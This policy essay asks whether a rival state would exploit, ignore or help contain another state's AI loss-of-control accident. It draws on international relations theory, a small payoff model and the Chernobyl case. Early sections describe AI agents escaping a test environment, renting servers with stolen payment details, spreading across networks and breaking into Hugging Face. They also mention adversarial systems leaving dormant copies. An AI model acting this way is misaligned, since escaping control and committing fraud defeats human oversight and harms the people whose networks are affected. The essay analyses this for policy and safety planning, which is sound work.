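# Would a State Exploit a Rival's AI Accident or Help Contain It?

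## What could a state do when a rival loses control of an AI system?

When a rival loses control of an AI system, a state might try to gain from the crisis, stay out of it, or help end it. Governments have often faced this choice when disaster struck a rival. Advanced AI adds a new kind of disaster, in which a system that its developer can no longer direct or stop can cross borders over ordinary computer networks.

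In a hypothetical case, a laboratory in one state is testing a few hundred copies of a new model on hacking tasks. The copies escape the test environment, rent servers abroad with stolen payment details and spread through company and university networks in a dozen countries, including the state's main rival. The rival's cyber-response team notices the traffic, and within a day its analysts trace it to the laboratory, which has announced nothing and may not yet understand what has happened. The public doesn't know about the escape, and the laboratory's own government may not either. The rival's leaders could publish what they know, use it, keep it secret while they protect their own networks, or call the other government.

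The case is larger than any on record, but it isn't far-fetched. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in July 2026, models under test at the company got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models.

### What counts as losing control

The copies in the hypothetical case are AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes agents as AI tools "empowered to take action on their own". Each agent runs on a model, which consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and study the model.

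A state's options depend heavily on where the model's weights are. If the escaped agents still depend on a model running in the laboratory's own data centre, the laboratory can stop them by switching that model off. If they have copied the weights to machines abroad, switching it off won't stop them, and another state may find a working copy of its rival's best model on a server inside its own borders.

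An AI accident is serious harm, or the threat of it, from an AI system acting in ways its developer did not intend. It becomes a loss of control when the people responsible for the system can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. The origin state is the one whose developer or government was responsible for the failed system. The responding state is the rival deciding how to react. Much of the damage may fall outside the origin state, and spillover is the part that reaches the responding state.

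Researchers do not agree on where loss of control begins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower threshold, which is met when people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, compared these and other definitions, found no consensus, and proposed a scale instead. "Deviation", the lowest level, causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction.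 The term can also cover very minor incidents, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails technically qualifies.

The lower threshold seems more useful for asking how a rival would react, because the rival has to start deciding on the first day, when nobody can know whether control will come back. The high threshold would also exclude everything that has happened so far, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), citing the Safety Report, puts current capabilities below what a loss of control would require. A rival's decision could make the most difference in the middle of the scale set out by Stix and colleagues, because the damage there is already large and people can still stop it.

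Severity also affects whether the responding state can treat the accident as somebody else's problem. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that losing control of a system stronger than national militaries would endanger everyone, including the state that built it, though the paper takes no position on how likely that is. A state could more easily treat an accident as somebody else's problem if the AI agents only corrupted the records of one foreign bank.

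### Accident, attack and crime

Accidents and attacks differ in intent. In a deliberate attack, a government directs an AI system to do harm, or has someone else do so. In criminal misuse, private actors give the orders. Brookings, the Washington think tank, gives the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a large utility or bank, in which hundreds or thousands of agents could search for weaknesses in parallel. In an accident, nobody in charge of the system wanted the result. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* makes much the same distinctions and notes that arms control has dealt chiefly with states threatening other states. Governments therefore have more practice with attacks than with criminal misuse or accidents.

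The line between an accident and deliberate harm blurs when an AI system itself works against the people trying to stop it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls this "adversarial" loss of control and reserves "accidental" for systemic failures, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise them. The distinction matters to engineers because an adversarial system may adapt or leave dormant copies behind. Between governments, though, both count as accidents as long as no human chose the harm.

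The other awkward case starts as misuse and becomes a loss of control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that one person releasing a capable agent without safeguards would be enough to cause this. A responding state would want to know whether the other government had any part in the release and whether it is now trying to stop the agent.

A state may not learn quickly that its rival has lost control of an AI system. Attribution means establishing who or what caused an incident and whether it was deliberate, which is usually harder. The analysts in the hypothetical case have traced the agents to a laboratory, but a state could attack using a laboratory's agents and call the result an accident. NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes Stella Biderman, who directs the AI research non-profit EleutherAI, on the Hugging Face break-in: "If this was a Chinese model, it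 would be considered an act of cyberwarfare." The same essay includes a dissent from Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, who thinks Washington is unlikely to blame China wrongly for an attack on critical infrastructure, and that retaliation would probably stay limited if it did.

### Exploiting the crisis

A state exploits an accident when it uses the origin state's crisis for economic, diplomatic, intelligence or military gain. The easiest way to do this is through propaganda. The exploiting state can use its state media to present the escape as proof that the origin state's companies are reckless, and its diplomats can repeat this to governments that are choosing whose AI rules to follow.

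A state could also win over customers, perhaps without any government effort. Hugging Face analysed the July break-in with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model is open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, shows how an American laboratory's accident can become good publicity for a Chinese product.

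Espionage is more serious. An emergency brings outside contractors, hurried changes to access rights and exhausted staff, all of which help a spy. Spies would want the model's weights or the methods used to train them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) already urges governments to protect both better. The rival could also speed up its own laboratories while the origin state halts work to find the fault. American officials have this possibility in mind even without an accident. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejecting a pause in AI development "because the Chinese won't pause".

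The most extreme options are coercion and military action. The responding state could threaten to sabotage the origin state's data centres unless that state shuts down a whole research programme, or it could move against disputed territory while the origin state's leaders are busy with the accident. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes a scenario in which the United States threatens cyberattacks on Chinese data centres to stop Beijing from reaching superintelligence, whether or not Beijing could control it. If an AI system had actually escaped, the responding state could justify such a threat on safety grounds, perhaps sincerely.

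These forms of exploitation affect the accident differently. Hostile television coverage does not stop an engineer from shutting down a server. Stealing the weights creates another copy of a model that has just proved hard to control, held by people who may not know what went wrong with it. Racing ahead does not affect the current accident but makes another more likely. A military threat is probably the worst for containment, because it distracts the officials handling the accident and gives them a reason to hide what they know.

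### Staying aloof

A state stays aloof when it protects itself without helping the origin state or seeking gain from its crisis. In the hypothetical case, the rival might fix the software flaws the agents are using, block traffic from the laboratory's addresses, and say nothing. It could also go much further and cut network links with the origin state or the outside world. Gruetzemacher's list of emergency measures includes dividing up national networks and, in the most severe class of accidents, separating infrastructure across borders.

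In his framework, however, these are ways to contain an accident, and the most drastic of them are international. Cutting a cable can therefore be either aloofness or help. It may trap the agents if the two governments agree on when to cut and which route. A rival that cuts the link without warning protects itself, but may also stop engineers in the origin state from tracking the agents across it. Staying silent can do harm too, because the rival's analysts knew about the escape before any announcement, and a day's warning might have been the most valuable help they could have given.

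### Helping to contain the accident

A state can help by making the accident easier to end. A single call could warn the rival that its agents are in the responding state's networks and say when they were first seen. The responding state could also share technical details, such as the addresses of infected servers and records of what the agents did there. It could go further by lending specialists, or by acting on its own territory to seize rented machines and freeze the accounts that pay for them.

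Joint containment, in which both governments shut down systems under a common plan, is the most demanding degree of cooperation. It may also be unavoidable. Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment, which stops the system from operating freely, and neutralisation, which removes it. If officials lift containment before neutralisation is complete, the system can operate freely again. The origin state has no legal authority over a copy on a server in the rival's territory. He concludes that an accident in a single state could require states either to coordinate or to violate other countries' sovereignty.

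Some acts help contain a rival's accident and also create a chance to exploit it. If a state's police seize a server holding model weights stolen from a rival country, they take one copy out of circulation but also acquire it for their own government. Whether the seizure turns out to be help or exploitation depends on what they do with the disk afterwards, which the rival may never be able to check.

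### Mixed responses

A government could combine several responses or switch between them. It could warn the origin state in private and denounce it in public on the same afternoon. It could hold back for two days, then offer all the help it can after the agents reach its own hospitals. The order matters, because a government that has just caught a rival stealing from its laboratory is unlikely to let that rival's specialists in. Mixed signals are normal between Washington and Beijing. In late August 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, China's state broadcaster attacked the American developer Anthropic and set out principles for AI talks with the United States in the same post.

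Treating the state as a single actor is also a simplification. An intelligence service will see a chance to gather intelligence while the foreign ministry is drafting an offer of help, and the leader may hear from only one of them. According to the Chinese account, Trump and Xi pledged more cooperation on AI at their summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. Only days earlier, American agencies had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes an economist who attributes the restrictions to divisions inside the US administration.

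Firms and scientists have their own reasons to act. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, stresses that a Chinese model helped an American company defend itself after the American models it tried first refused the work. No official in Beijing had to approve this, because the model's weights were already public. Scientists have begun to develop a shared vocabulary. Stix and colleagues cite a consensus statement on loss of control from a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, which experts from universities and AI companies signed.

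### What the origin state decides

The outcome also depends on what the origin state discloses. That state usually knows best which model escaped, what task it had, whether its weights have left the facility and what might stop it. Sharing this early lets the rival distinguish an accident from an attack with more confidence and know what to look for, while denying everything leaves the rival with only the evidence from the intrusion. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, finds it unclear how the US or China would convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents into sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

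A government or company may keep quiet about an AI accident because disclosure invites lawsuits, reveals weak points to spies and embarrasses a national champion. Kyle Chan of Brookings says in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". A government may also stay silent because nobody has told it about the accident. Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy, told the broadcaster VOA that the US and China would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergencies, says California, New York and the EU require such reports, but it finds no US federal plan for responding once a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

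The state that lost control must also decide whether to accept help. That may be harder than deciding to offer it, since useful help often means showing a rival the failed system's logs and design. If the state refuses, a rival that offered help looks the same from outside as one that never did, so inaction is weak evidence of what the rival wanted to do.

### Why the United States and China

The United States and China are the main case because they lead in advanced AI and the gap between them is small enough that an accident could affect the competition. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, sees America as ahead but China as close enough to believe it can catch up. The two governments have also begun to prepare for an accident. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree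 to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

An AI accident could start in either the United States or China. Most of the known incidents have come from American laboratories, but in October 2026 investigators reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had sought information from a map app. According to an account in Khaleej Times, Tencent's AI division conceded that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways but said it had found no deliberate targeting.

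## When does a state gain more by helping than by exploiting?

A responding state gains more by helping when the harm it expects from its rival's accident outweighs both the burden of helping and whatever it could have gained by exploiting the crisis. Even a government willing to commit resources to ending the accident can gain more by stealing from the laboratory. Political scientists have debated since the 1980s why states turn down cooperation that would benefit them, and much of that debate applies to AI accidents.

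### Relative gains

Absolute gains measure how much better off a state is than before, while relative gains measure how its position changes against its rival's. Suppose two economies have sizes of 120 and 100, and an AI accident takes 20 from the larger and 5 from the smaller. The smaller economy has lost 5 in absolute terms, but the gap has shrunk from 20 to 5, so a government that looked only at the gap would count the accident as a gain. The Open University's *China and the USA* uses the two countries' national incomes to make the same point, that if each government judges its gains only against the other's, every dealing between them becomes zero-sum.

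Liberal institutionalists, a school of international relations theory, hold that states can cooperate for mutual benefit even though no authority stands above them, and that international institutions make this easier. Grieco (1988) gave the realist reply in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*. Realists put competition for power and security first, and they expect states to hold back from cooperating, in Grieco's words, "even when they share common interests". The realist Kenneth Waltz, quoted by the Open University, explained that large gains for both sides don't produce cooperation "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities". A government could agree that escaped AI agents are bad for everyone and still worry about what the rival's best laboratory will build once it has recovered.

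Grieco's opponents based much of their case on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives typical payoffs. Each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, while a lone defector loses nothing and the other player loses 10. Over three rounds, each player loses 15 if both always defect and only 3 if both always cooperate. Liberals take this as a reason to cooperate when states expect to meet again. Realists can answer that a state may still care more about its lead over its rival than about its own total.

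Whether concern for relative gains prevents cooperation depends on the situation. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that it does obstruct cooperation between two actors, but matters much less if their absolute gains don't already form a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof that the problem shrinks as the number of states grows.

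An AI accident involving the United States and China is close to the two-actor case, where relative gains matter most. But a severe accident isn't much like a prisoner's dilemma. If the agents are already in the responding state's power grid, that state benefits from shutting them down even if its rival gives nothing in return. Snidal's result therefore suggests that relative gains would matter most in small accidents and least in those that threaten both countries.

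The 2024 essay uses bargaining theory to argue that any good worth fighting over is divisible, so all gains are relative. This is true of part of what is at stake, such as customers, since one country gains what the other loses when they leave an American model for a Chinese one. But safety from agents that copy themselves isn't divisible in this way, because removing them from one country's servers also protects the other's.

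Powell's work is probably the most useful for predicting how a government would react. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traced a state's concern for relative gains to the constraints it faces, whereas earlier writers had mostly assumed that states simply have this preference. According to the 2024 essay, Powell's later work makes the concern depend on the security environment, including whether attack is easier than defence. So the same government might help a rival whose AI it regards as a commercial threat but refuse if it expected that AI to decide a war.

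Making the rival poorer can also make it more dangerous. *Trading with the Enemy* (Liberman, 1996) argues that states deciding whether to trade with a potential enemy must consider how much economic conflict would worsen the threat. Liberman was optimistic about cooperation after the Cold War partly because power was spread among several states, and that reason is weaker in a field with two leaders. His warning about economic conflict still applies, because a government that catches its rival profiting from an accident has a new reason to arm against it.

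### Windows of opportunity

A state may also exploit an accident because the chance will soon disappear. Van Evera's lecture notes for an MIT course, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, call such chances windows. When relative power shifts sharply, one state has a window of opportunity and the other a window of vulnerability, and war becomes more likely. A declining state may prefer war now to war later. It may also rush its diplomacy, leaving no time for warnings, or give up on agreements because it expects the rising state to break them once it is stronger.

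An AI accident could give a rival the chance to exploit it within hours, as the laboratory halts its work and the crisis occupies its government. A rival that trails in AI and fears falling further behind has the most reason to act, since it may not get another chance. The leading state has less to steal from a follower that has an accident, though it might try to turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one.

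The origin state would like to get help by promising to share what it learns or to slow down afterwards. The rival has little reason to believe this, because the origin state will no longer need its help once the agents are gone. The political scientist James Fearon has traced wars to the same inability to make binding promises while power is shifting. One way around the problem is to give the rival something in advance, such as logs handed over while the agents are still running, which are worth more to it than any promise about next year.

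A state may gain less through such a window than its leaders expect. Van Evera considers windows "common in perception, rare in reality", and his *Causes of War* attributes many modern wars to leaders who wrongly believed in them. By his count, nine major wars since 1756 arguably grew out of real or imagined windows.

There are reasons to expect the same of an AI accident. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers, often in disagreement, about AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Fearon argues there that even a huge AI-driven advantage would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. A few weeks of confusion in one laboratory would presumably give the rival's opponent a much smaller advantage. Jackson compares the longer competition to a marathon, which a country wins by accumulating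 the most benefit from AI after subtracting the harm from accidents. Over that timescale, a month lost at one laboratory hardly matters.

Theft is different because stolen weights and training methods keep some of their value after the chance to exploit the accident has passed. They are probably what a state that is behind would be most tempted to take. It is less clear that such a state would gain by speeding up its own laboratories, since Miles Brundage, in the same collection, argues that racing leads developers to cut corners on safety.

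None of this helps if leaders believe the window for exploiting the accident is large. In his paper in the collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI, regardless of what the technology can do. An adviser could do a lot of harm by wrongly telling a president that what happens this week will determine the course of the century.

### An illustrative model

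A small model makes it possible to weigh these motives against each other. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

Let D be the damage in the origin state if containment fails, and q the chance that it fails. The responding state suffers spillover of sD and values its rival's loss at wD. A government that cares only about its own losses has a w of zero, and w rises with its concern for relative gains. The responding state's expected value is:

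−qD(s − w)

The government then subtracts what it gives up to help, or adds what it gains by exploiting. The term s − w is its net stake in containment. If w is larger than s, the government prefers that containment fail.

Suppose D is 100 and containment has a 0.5 chance of failing if the responding state stays out. Helping lowers that chance to 0.3 but reduces the state's payoff by 3. Exploiting raises it to 0.6, perhaps because threats distract the people handling the accident, but adds 8 to the payoff. At a net stake of 0.25, staying out is worth −0.5 × 100 × 0.25, or −12.5. Helping is worth −7.5 minus 3, or −10.5. Exploiting is worth −15 plus 8, or −7.

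| Net stake (s − w) | Stay aloof | Help contain | Exploit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.5 | −4.5 | +5 | Exploit |
| 0.25 | −12.5 | −10.5 | −7 | Exploit |
| 0.6 | −30 | −21 | −28 | Help contain |

At a net stake of 0.05, the accident mostly affects others, and the state gains by exploiting it. If exploiting offered no gain, the state would do best to stay out, because the burden of helping would outweigh the benefit. At 0.6, the danger is great enough that even a gain of 8 from exploiting doesn't make up for the higher chance of failure.

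The middle row, where the net stake is 0.25, matters most. There the state prefers helping to standing by, but it still exploits the accident. Its diplomats could honestly say that their country wants the accident contained. With these numbers, helping becomes better than standing by at a net stake of 0.15, but better than exploiting only at about 0.37. Showing that a rival has an interest in containment therefore establishes only that its stake is above the lower threshold.

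Helping beats exploiting when the net stake exceeds the upper threshold, which is the cost of help plus the gain from exploiting, all divided by D times the difference between the two chances of failure. Here that is 11/30, or about 0.37. If the origin state protected its weights so well that exploiting brought in only 2, the threshold would fall to about 0.17. A laboratory that keeps its model secure during an emergency therefore makes its rival more likely to help, as well as protecting its own trade secrets.

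The parameter w is the weight a government puts on relative gains. In an accident with a spillover s of 0.4, a government with a w of zero narrowly prefers to help, because helping is worth −15 and exploiting −16. A government with the same spillover but a w of 0.2 exploits, because exploiting is worth −4 and helping −9.

Greater damage doesn't always make help more likely. If D rises tenfold while the cost of help and the gain from exploiting stay the same, the threshold falls to about 0.04 and nearly any affected state helps. If both grow in proportion to D, the threshold doesn't change. Jackson cites scenarios in which AI incidents cost millions to billions of dollars or more but fall well short of a national catastrophe. Accidents of that size could easily leave a foreign government with a small stake in containment. Jackson also warns about incidents that spread through infrastructure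 and supply chains, and these would raise s.

The choice also depends heavily on how useful the responding state's help would be. If its help reduced the chance of failure only from 0.5 to 0.45, the net stake would have to exceed 0.6 for helping to beat staying aloof, and about 0.73 for helping to beat exploiting. A government with no relevant evidence, expertise or servers on its territory may stay aloof because it can't do much.

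### Free-riding

Free-riding means benefiting from something while leaving others to provide it. States can free-ride on containment because a state whose networks are at risk becomes safer when the agents are stopped, no matter who stops them. The responding state may expect the origin state to do most of the work, since the origin state usually suffers most. It may also leave the rest to the origin state's allies and the companies whose servers the agents have rented.

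Suppose a third country could give the same help, and that one helper is enough. A state with a net stake of 0.25 gets −10.5 if it helps and −7.5 if the other country helps instead. If neither helps, each gets −12.5. Leaving exploitation aside, each would help if it knew the other wouldn't, but would prefer that the other do it.

The two countries could agree by phone on which of them will help. If they can't coordinate, one equilibrium is for each to help 40 percent of the time, because at that rate the other does equally well by helping or waiting. Neither helps in 36 percent of cases. With three possible helpers in the same position, nobody helps in about 46 percent of cases.

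Snidal's argument implies that involving more states weakens the concern for relative gains, but it also makes it easier for each government to assume that another will act. Free-riding is probably the smaller problem between Washington and Beijing, because often only one of them will have the authority to seize a particular server, and no third country can do it for them.

A state is most comfortable exploiting the crisis while others contain it. If another country's help reduces the chance of failure to 0.3 and exploitation pushes it back up to 0.4, the exploiter in the middle row gets −2, compared with −7 when nobody helps. Help from third countries can therefore make exploitation more attractive.

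### Uncertain spillover

Real leaders don't know s. On the first day they may not know how many copies have escaped, whether their own systems are vulnerable, or whether the event is an accident. Sarah Kreps, in the collection on artificial general intelligence, sees uncertainty about rivals' capabilities and intentions as the main source of instability before such AI arrives. An accident would add uncertainty about the escaped system itself.

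Suppose the net stake is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.6. At the average of 0.325, exploiting is worth −11.5 and helping −12.75, so a government that decides using the average exploits. If it could learn the true figure first, it would exploit in the mild case and help in the severe one, for an average of −8. That is 3.5 better than exploiting without knowing, so the information is worth more than the cost of helping.

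The origin state can supply some of that information, but it has a reason to exaggerate the danger if it wants help. A list of infected servers in the rival's territory is more convincing than a warning from the origin state's foreign ministry, because the rival can check the list.

The agents may keep spreading while a state waits for certainty, so there is a case for beginning with help that takes little effort. A government that passes on a warning can still change course days later, but one that steals an AI model can't undo the theft if the accident then reaches its own hospitals. The model of the state's decision leaves this out because it has the state choose only once.

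### Mixed responses

The model also limits the state to one response. Suppose the state could instead combine a private warning with public blame, and that this reduced the chance of failure to 0.35, cost 3 and brought in 4. The state would then gain more from the combination than from exploiting the accident once its net stake reached 0.28, and more than from help alone until the stake reached 0.8. It would therefore start giving some help at a lower stake than it would if limited to one response, though it would also be profiting from the accident.

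The benefit of mixing help with exploitation depends on whether the origin state's leaders tolerate it. If they refuse help from a government that is publicly insulting them, the chance that containment fails rises again and the mixture loses most of its value.

### Reputation and the next accident

A state that exploits a rival's accident may later need help with its own. Jackson expects accidents to recur, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that in complex systems whose parts are tightly connected, some failures will interact in ways nobody foresaw, however good the safety devices are. AI agents working inside such systems would add to the complexity and act faster than people can respond.

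If accidents recur, exploiting one leads to a future loss that the table omits. In the middle row, a future loss above 3.5 makes helping the best choice. At a net stake of 0.05, a future loss above 7.5 also stops the state from exploiting, but it then stays aloof. The origin state would have to offer something extra to get help from a state in so little danger.

Concern for reputation deters exploitation only when the other side would find out. A government has to denounce its rival in public and will expect a response, but it can copy a model's weights in secret, with no harm to its reputation if nobody notices. The threat of losing future help therefore deters the milder forms of exploitation most and the theft of weights least.

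It also fails if leaders think there will be no next time. According to the 2024 essay on relative gains, a repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes a different game once one side can eliminate the other. A government that believed the first country to build superintelligent AI would permanently dominate the rest would see little reason to protect its reputation. A government also has little reputation to lose if its rival already assumes the worst of it.

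### Domestic politics

The model treats the state as a single rational actor. In his 1988 article, Grieco defends a state-centred theory but acknowledges research finding that bureaucratic rivalry, small-group dynamics and the psychology of leaders in a crisis all make states less unified and less rational.

A leader who helps a rival risks being accused of rescuing an enemy and gets little credit, because the public doesn't notice an outage that never happened. Blaming the rival is easy and popular. If the political risk doubles the cost of help from 3 to 6, the net stake at which helping beats exploiting rises from about 0.37 to 0.47. A government whose net stake falls between those values would then exploit an accident that its own officials think it should help to end.

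Secrecy can reduce the political risk of helping a rival. A technical warning between two cyber-response teams needn't make the news, but sending specialists to the rival's laboratory probably would. Businesses that depend on the affected networks may also press the government to help. Once the accident has shut down hospitals at home, doing nothing is politically riskier for a leader than helping a rival.

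## How did the Soviet Union's rivals respond to Chernobyl?

Western governments responded to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 by offering help, protecting their own citizens and criticising the Soviet Union, sometimes all in one statement. Historians can follow both sides' choices in unusual detail because archives have released many records of the Reagan administration and of the Politburo, the small committee that ran the Soviet Union. The United States, Moscow's main rival, suffered less spillover than its allies in Western Europe, and little overall.

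### The first week

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, reactor four at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. The blast destroyed the core, and a fire then carried radioactive material into the air for about ten days. Soviet leaders at first received bad information. According to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of declassified documents, the plant's director reported that the fire was out and the reactor undamaged. The Energy Ministry initially reported that evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat was unnecessary. Moscow reversed that judgment within a day, and buses evacuated almost 50,000 residents on 27 April.

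The Soviet government had still told nobody abroad when, on the morning of 28 April, a worker set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl. Swedish technicians first suspected their own reactors, then worked out from the wind and the mix of isotopes that the radioactive material came from a damaged reactor in the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow about it, and Moscow denied it.

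The Politburo discussed the accident the same day. Anatoly Dobrynin, who had just come home after 24 years as ambassador in Washington, suggested drawing on American experience with nuclear accidents. Gorbachev closed the discussion with a list of measures. According to the transcript published by the National Security Archive, one was to "prepare and publish an announcement for the press". That evening, Soviet television broadcast an announcement of a few sentences, which admitted an accident and a damaged reactor but gave no date or radiation levels.

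On 29 April, Soviet representatives asked nuclear specialists in Sweden and West Germany how to put out burning graphite, the material that had surrounded the reactor's fuel. In a White House statement preserved by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, American officials mentioned Soviet approaches to "some Western European countries" and said that nobody in the world had dealt with such a fire. Britain had fought a graphite fire in the 1950s, but with much less contamination. The Soviet Union was willing to ask its rivals for technical advice, which committed it to very little and did not require it to let anyone see the plant.

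The United States made its offer on the same day. Rozanne Ridgway, an assistant secretary of state, met Oleg Sokolov, the senior Soviet diplomat in Washington. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers Humanitarian, Technical Aid to Soviets*, the State Department offered "humanitarian and technical assistance" and asked for timely information.

Sokolov delivered Moscow's reply on the afternoon of 30 April. According to the text in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Accident* files, Moscow thanked Reagan but said it had enough materials and expertise of its own and needed no help from other states "at the present moment". The American diplomat who received Sokolov's two notes asked how high the radiation was at the site, whether Kiev and its water supply were in danger, and where the radiation was moving. Sokolov promised more information when it was available. The Americans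 noticed that one of the notes looked like a circular Moscow had sent to all its embassies.

Secretary of State George Shultz was careful not to take offence. When a television interviewer called the Soviet reply a refusal on 1 May, he said he wouldn't call it that, because the Soviets thought they could manage alone. He was inclined to give them "the benefit of the doubt" about the confusion of the first days, though he thought they could have released more information by then.

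### The doctor whom Moscow accepted

The Soviet government declined official American help but accepted a private offer. Armand Hammer, the head of Occidental Petroleum, had done business with Soviet leaders since Lenin's time. On 29 April he wrote to Gorbachev, offering the services of Robert Gale, a bone marrow specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and promising to pay for everything. High doses of radiation destroy bone marrow, which makes blood cells, and a transplant can sometimes save the patient. Sokolov told the State Department on 1 May that Moscow had accepted, and Gale flew in the next day.

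A cable in the Reagan Library files helps explain why this offer succeeded. Gale did not want to look "sponsored" by the US government. The State Department told its embassy to expect him to make contact quietly and to give him appropriate assistance. Moscow could therefore let in an American expert without admitting that it needed its rival's help. Gale was also going to a Moscow hospital, where he would learn about patients rather than reactors.

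Gale said at a press conference on 15 May that 299 people had been substantially exposed, according to an American embassy cable in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Accident* files. Of the 35 with the highest doses, 19 had received transplants and 28 were still alive, but he expected more deaths. The treatment achieved little: Gale and his Soviet colleagues later reported that two of the 13 patients who received bone marrow were alive after three years. The other transplants had used fetal liver cells.

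Even foreign doctors invited to help worked with incomplete data, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992), which reported on the journalist Alla Yaroshinskaya's findings in the newspaper *Izvestia*. The Politburo's own group on Chernobyl had counted 10,198 people in hospital by 12 May, 345 of them with symptoms of radiation sickness. Yaroshinskaya, who copied the group's secret minutes in 1991, accused the leadership of keeping different versions of the truth for different audiences.

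Gale's visit helped the victims but did not make the accident easier to contain. Soviet pilots dropped thousands of tonnes of sand, clay, lead and boron on the reactor, miners dug beneath it, and soldiers cleared radioactive debris by hand after remote-controlled machines failed. Western advice on graphite fires was probably the only foreign contribution to containment in the first weeks, and it likely changed little.

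### Rumours, criticism and self-protection

Without Soviet figures, Western media published greatly exaggerated ones. On 29 April the news agency UPI, citing a woman in Kiev, reported that about 2,000 people had died. On 2 May the *New York Post* ran a front-page report of 15,000 bodies in a mass grave. The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour, an American television programme, relayed a Swedish company's claim that two red spots in a satellite picture showed two meltdowns. In fact, only one reactor had been destroyed. Two workers had died on the first day, and another 28 people died of radiation sickness within months.

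Gorbachev later treated such stories as part of a campaign, but American officials also got the numbers wrong in private. In a classified memo since released through the National Security Archive, government analysts reported that the whole intelligence community found a death toll of two "preposterous". They guessed that about 100 people had been close to the reactor, but the night shift was small. In public, the State Department was more cautious than the press. On 1 May it advised its spokesmen that it had no indication of a second meltdown and too little information to judge whether the Soviets had the release under control.

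Official criticism focused on Soviet secrecy. Shultz argued that a country whose accident affects others is obliged to keep them informed. West German Chancellor Helmut Kohl scolded Moscow for waiting at least two days to disclose the accident and, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986), wanted the coming summit in Tokyo to prepare for cooperation in future accidents. These complaints embarrassed Moscow, but they also served a practical purpose, because governments needed radiation data to decide whether milk was safe for children.

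Western governments acted before they had the data. By 2 May, the CIA was reporting that West Germany, Sweden and Denmark required checks on food from the Soviet Union and Poland, and that Italy had temporarily banned Soviet food products. The United States advised Americans to avoid Kiev and offered to pay for children and women of childbearing age in its officials' families to leave Poland. These governments were staying aloof, although the food restrictions also deprived Soviet and Polish farmers of customers.

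The United States had little to fear from the accident, so in the previous section's model its stake in containment was small. On 16 May, its Environmental Protection Agency reported that only one of the 25 milk samples it had analysed the day before contained radioactive iodine, and that levels in rainwater were falling. Washington offered help anyway, probably because the offer required little effort, made the United States look generous and came with a request for information it wanted.

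### What Washington wanted from the Tokyo summit

The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), the main industrial democracies, met in Tokyo from 4 to 6 May. The State Department prepared a secret paper for Shultz on what the United States should seek there. The aim was a "firm, but moderate" allied response. The first proposal was to use allied anger to secure a treaty obliging states to report nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes nuclear safety, already had voluntary guidelines for such reporting. Soviet experts had helped to write them, but the Soviet Union didn't follow them.

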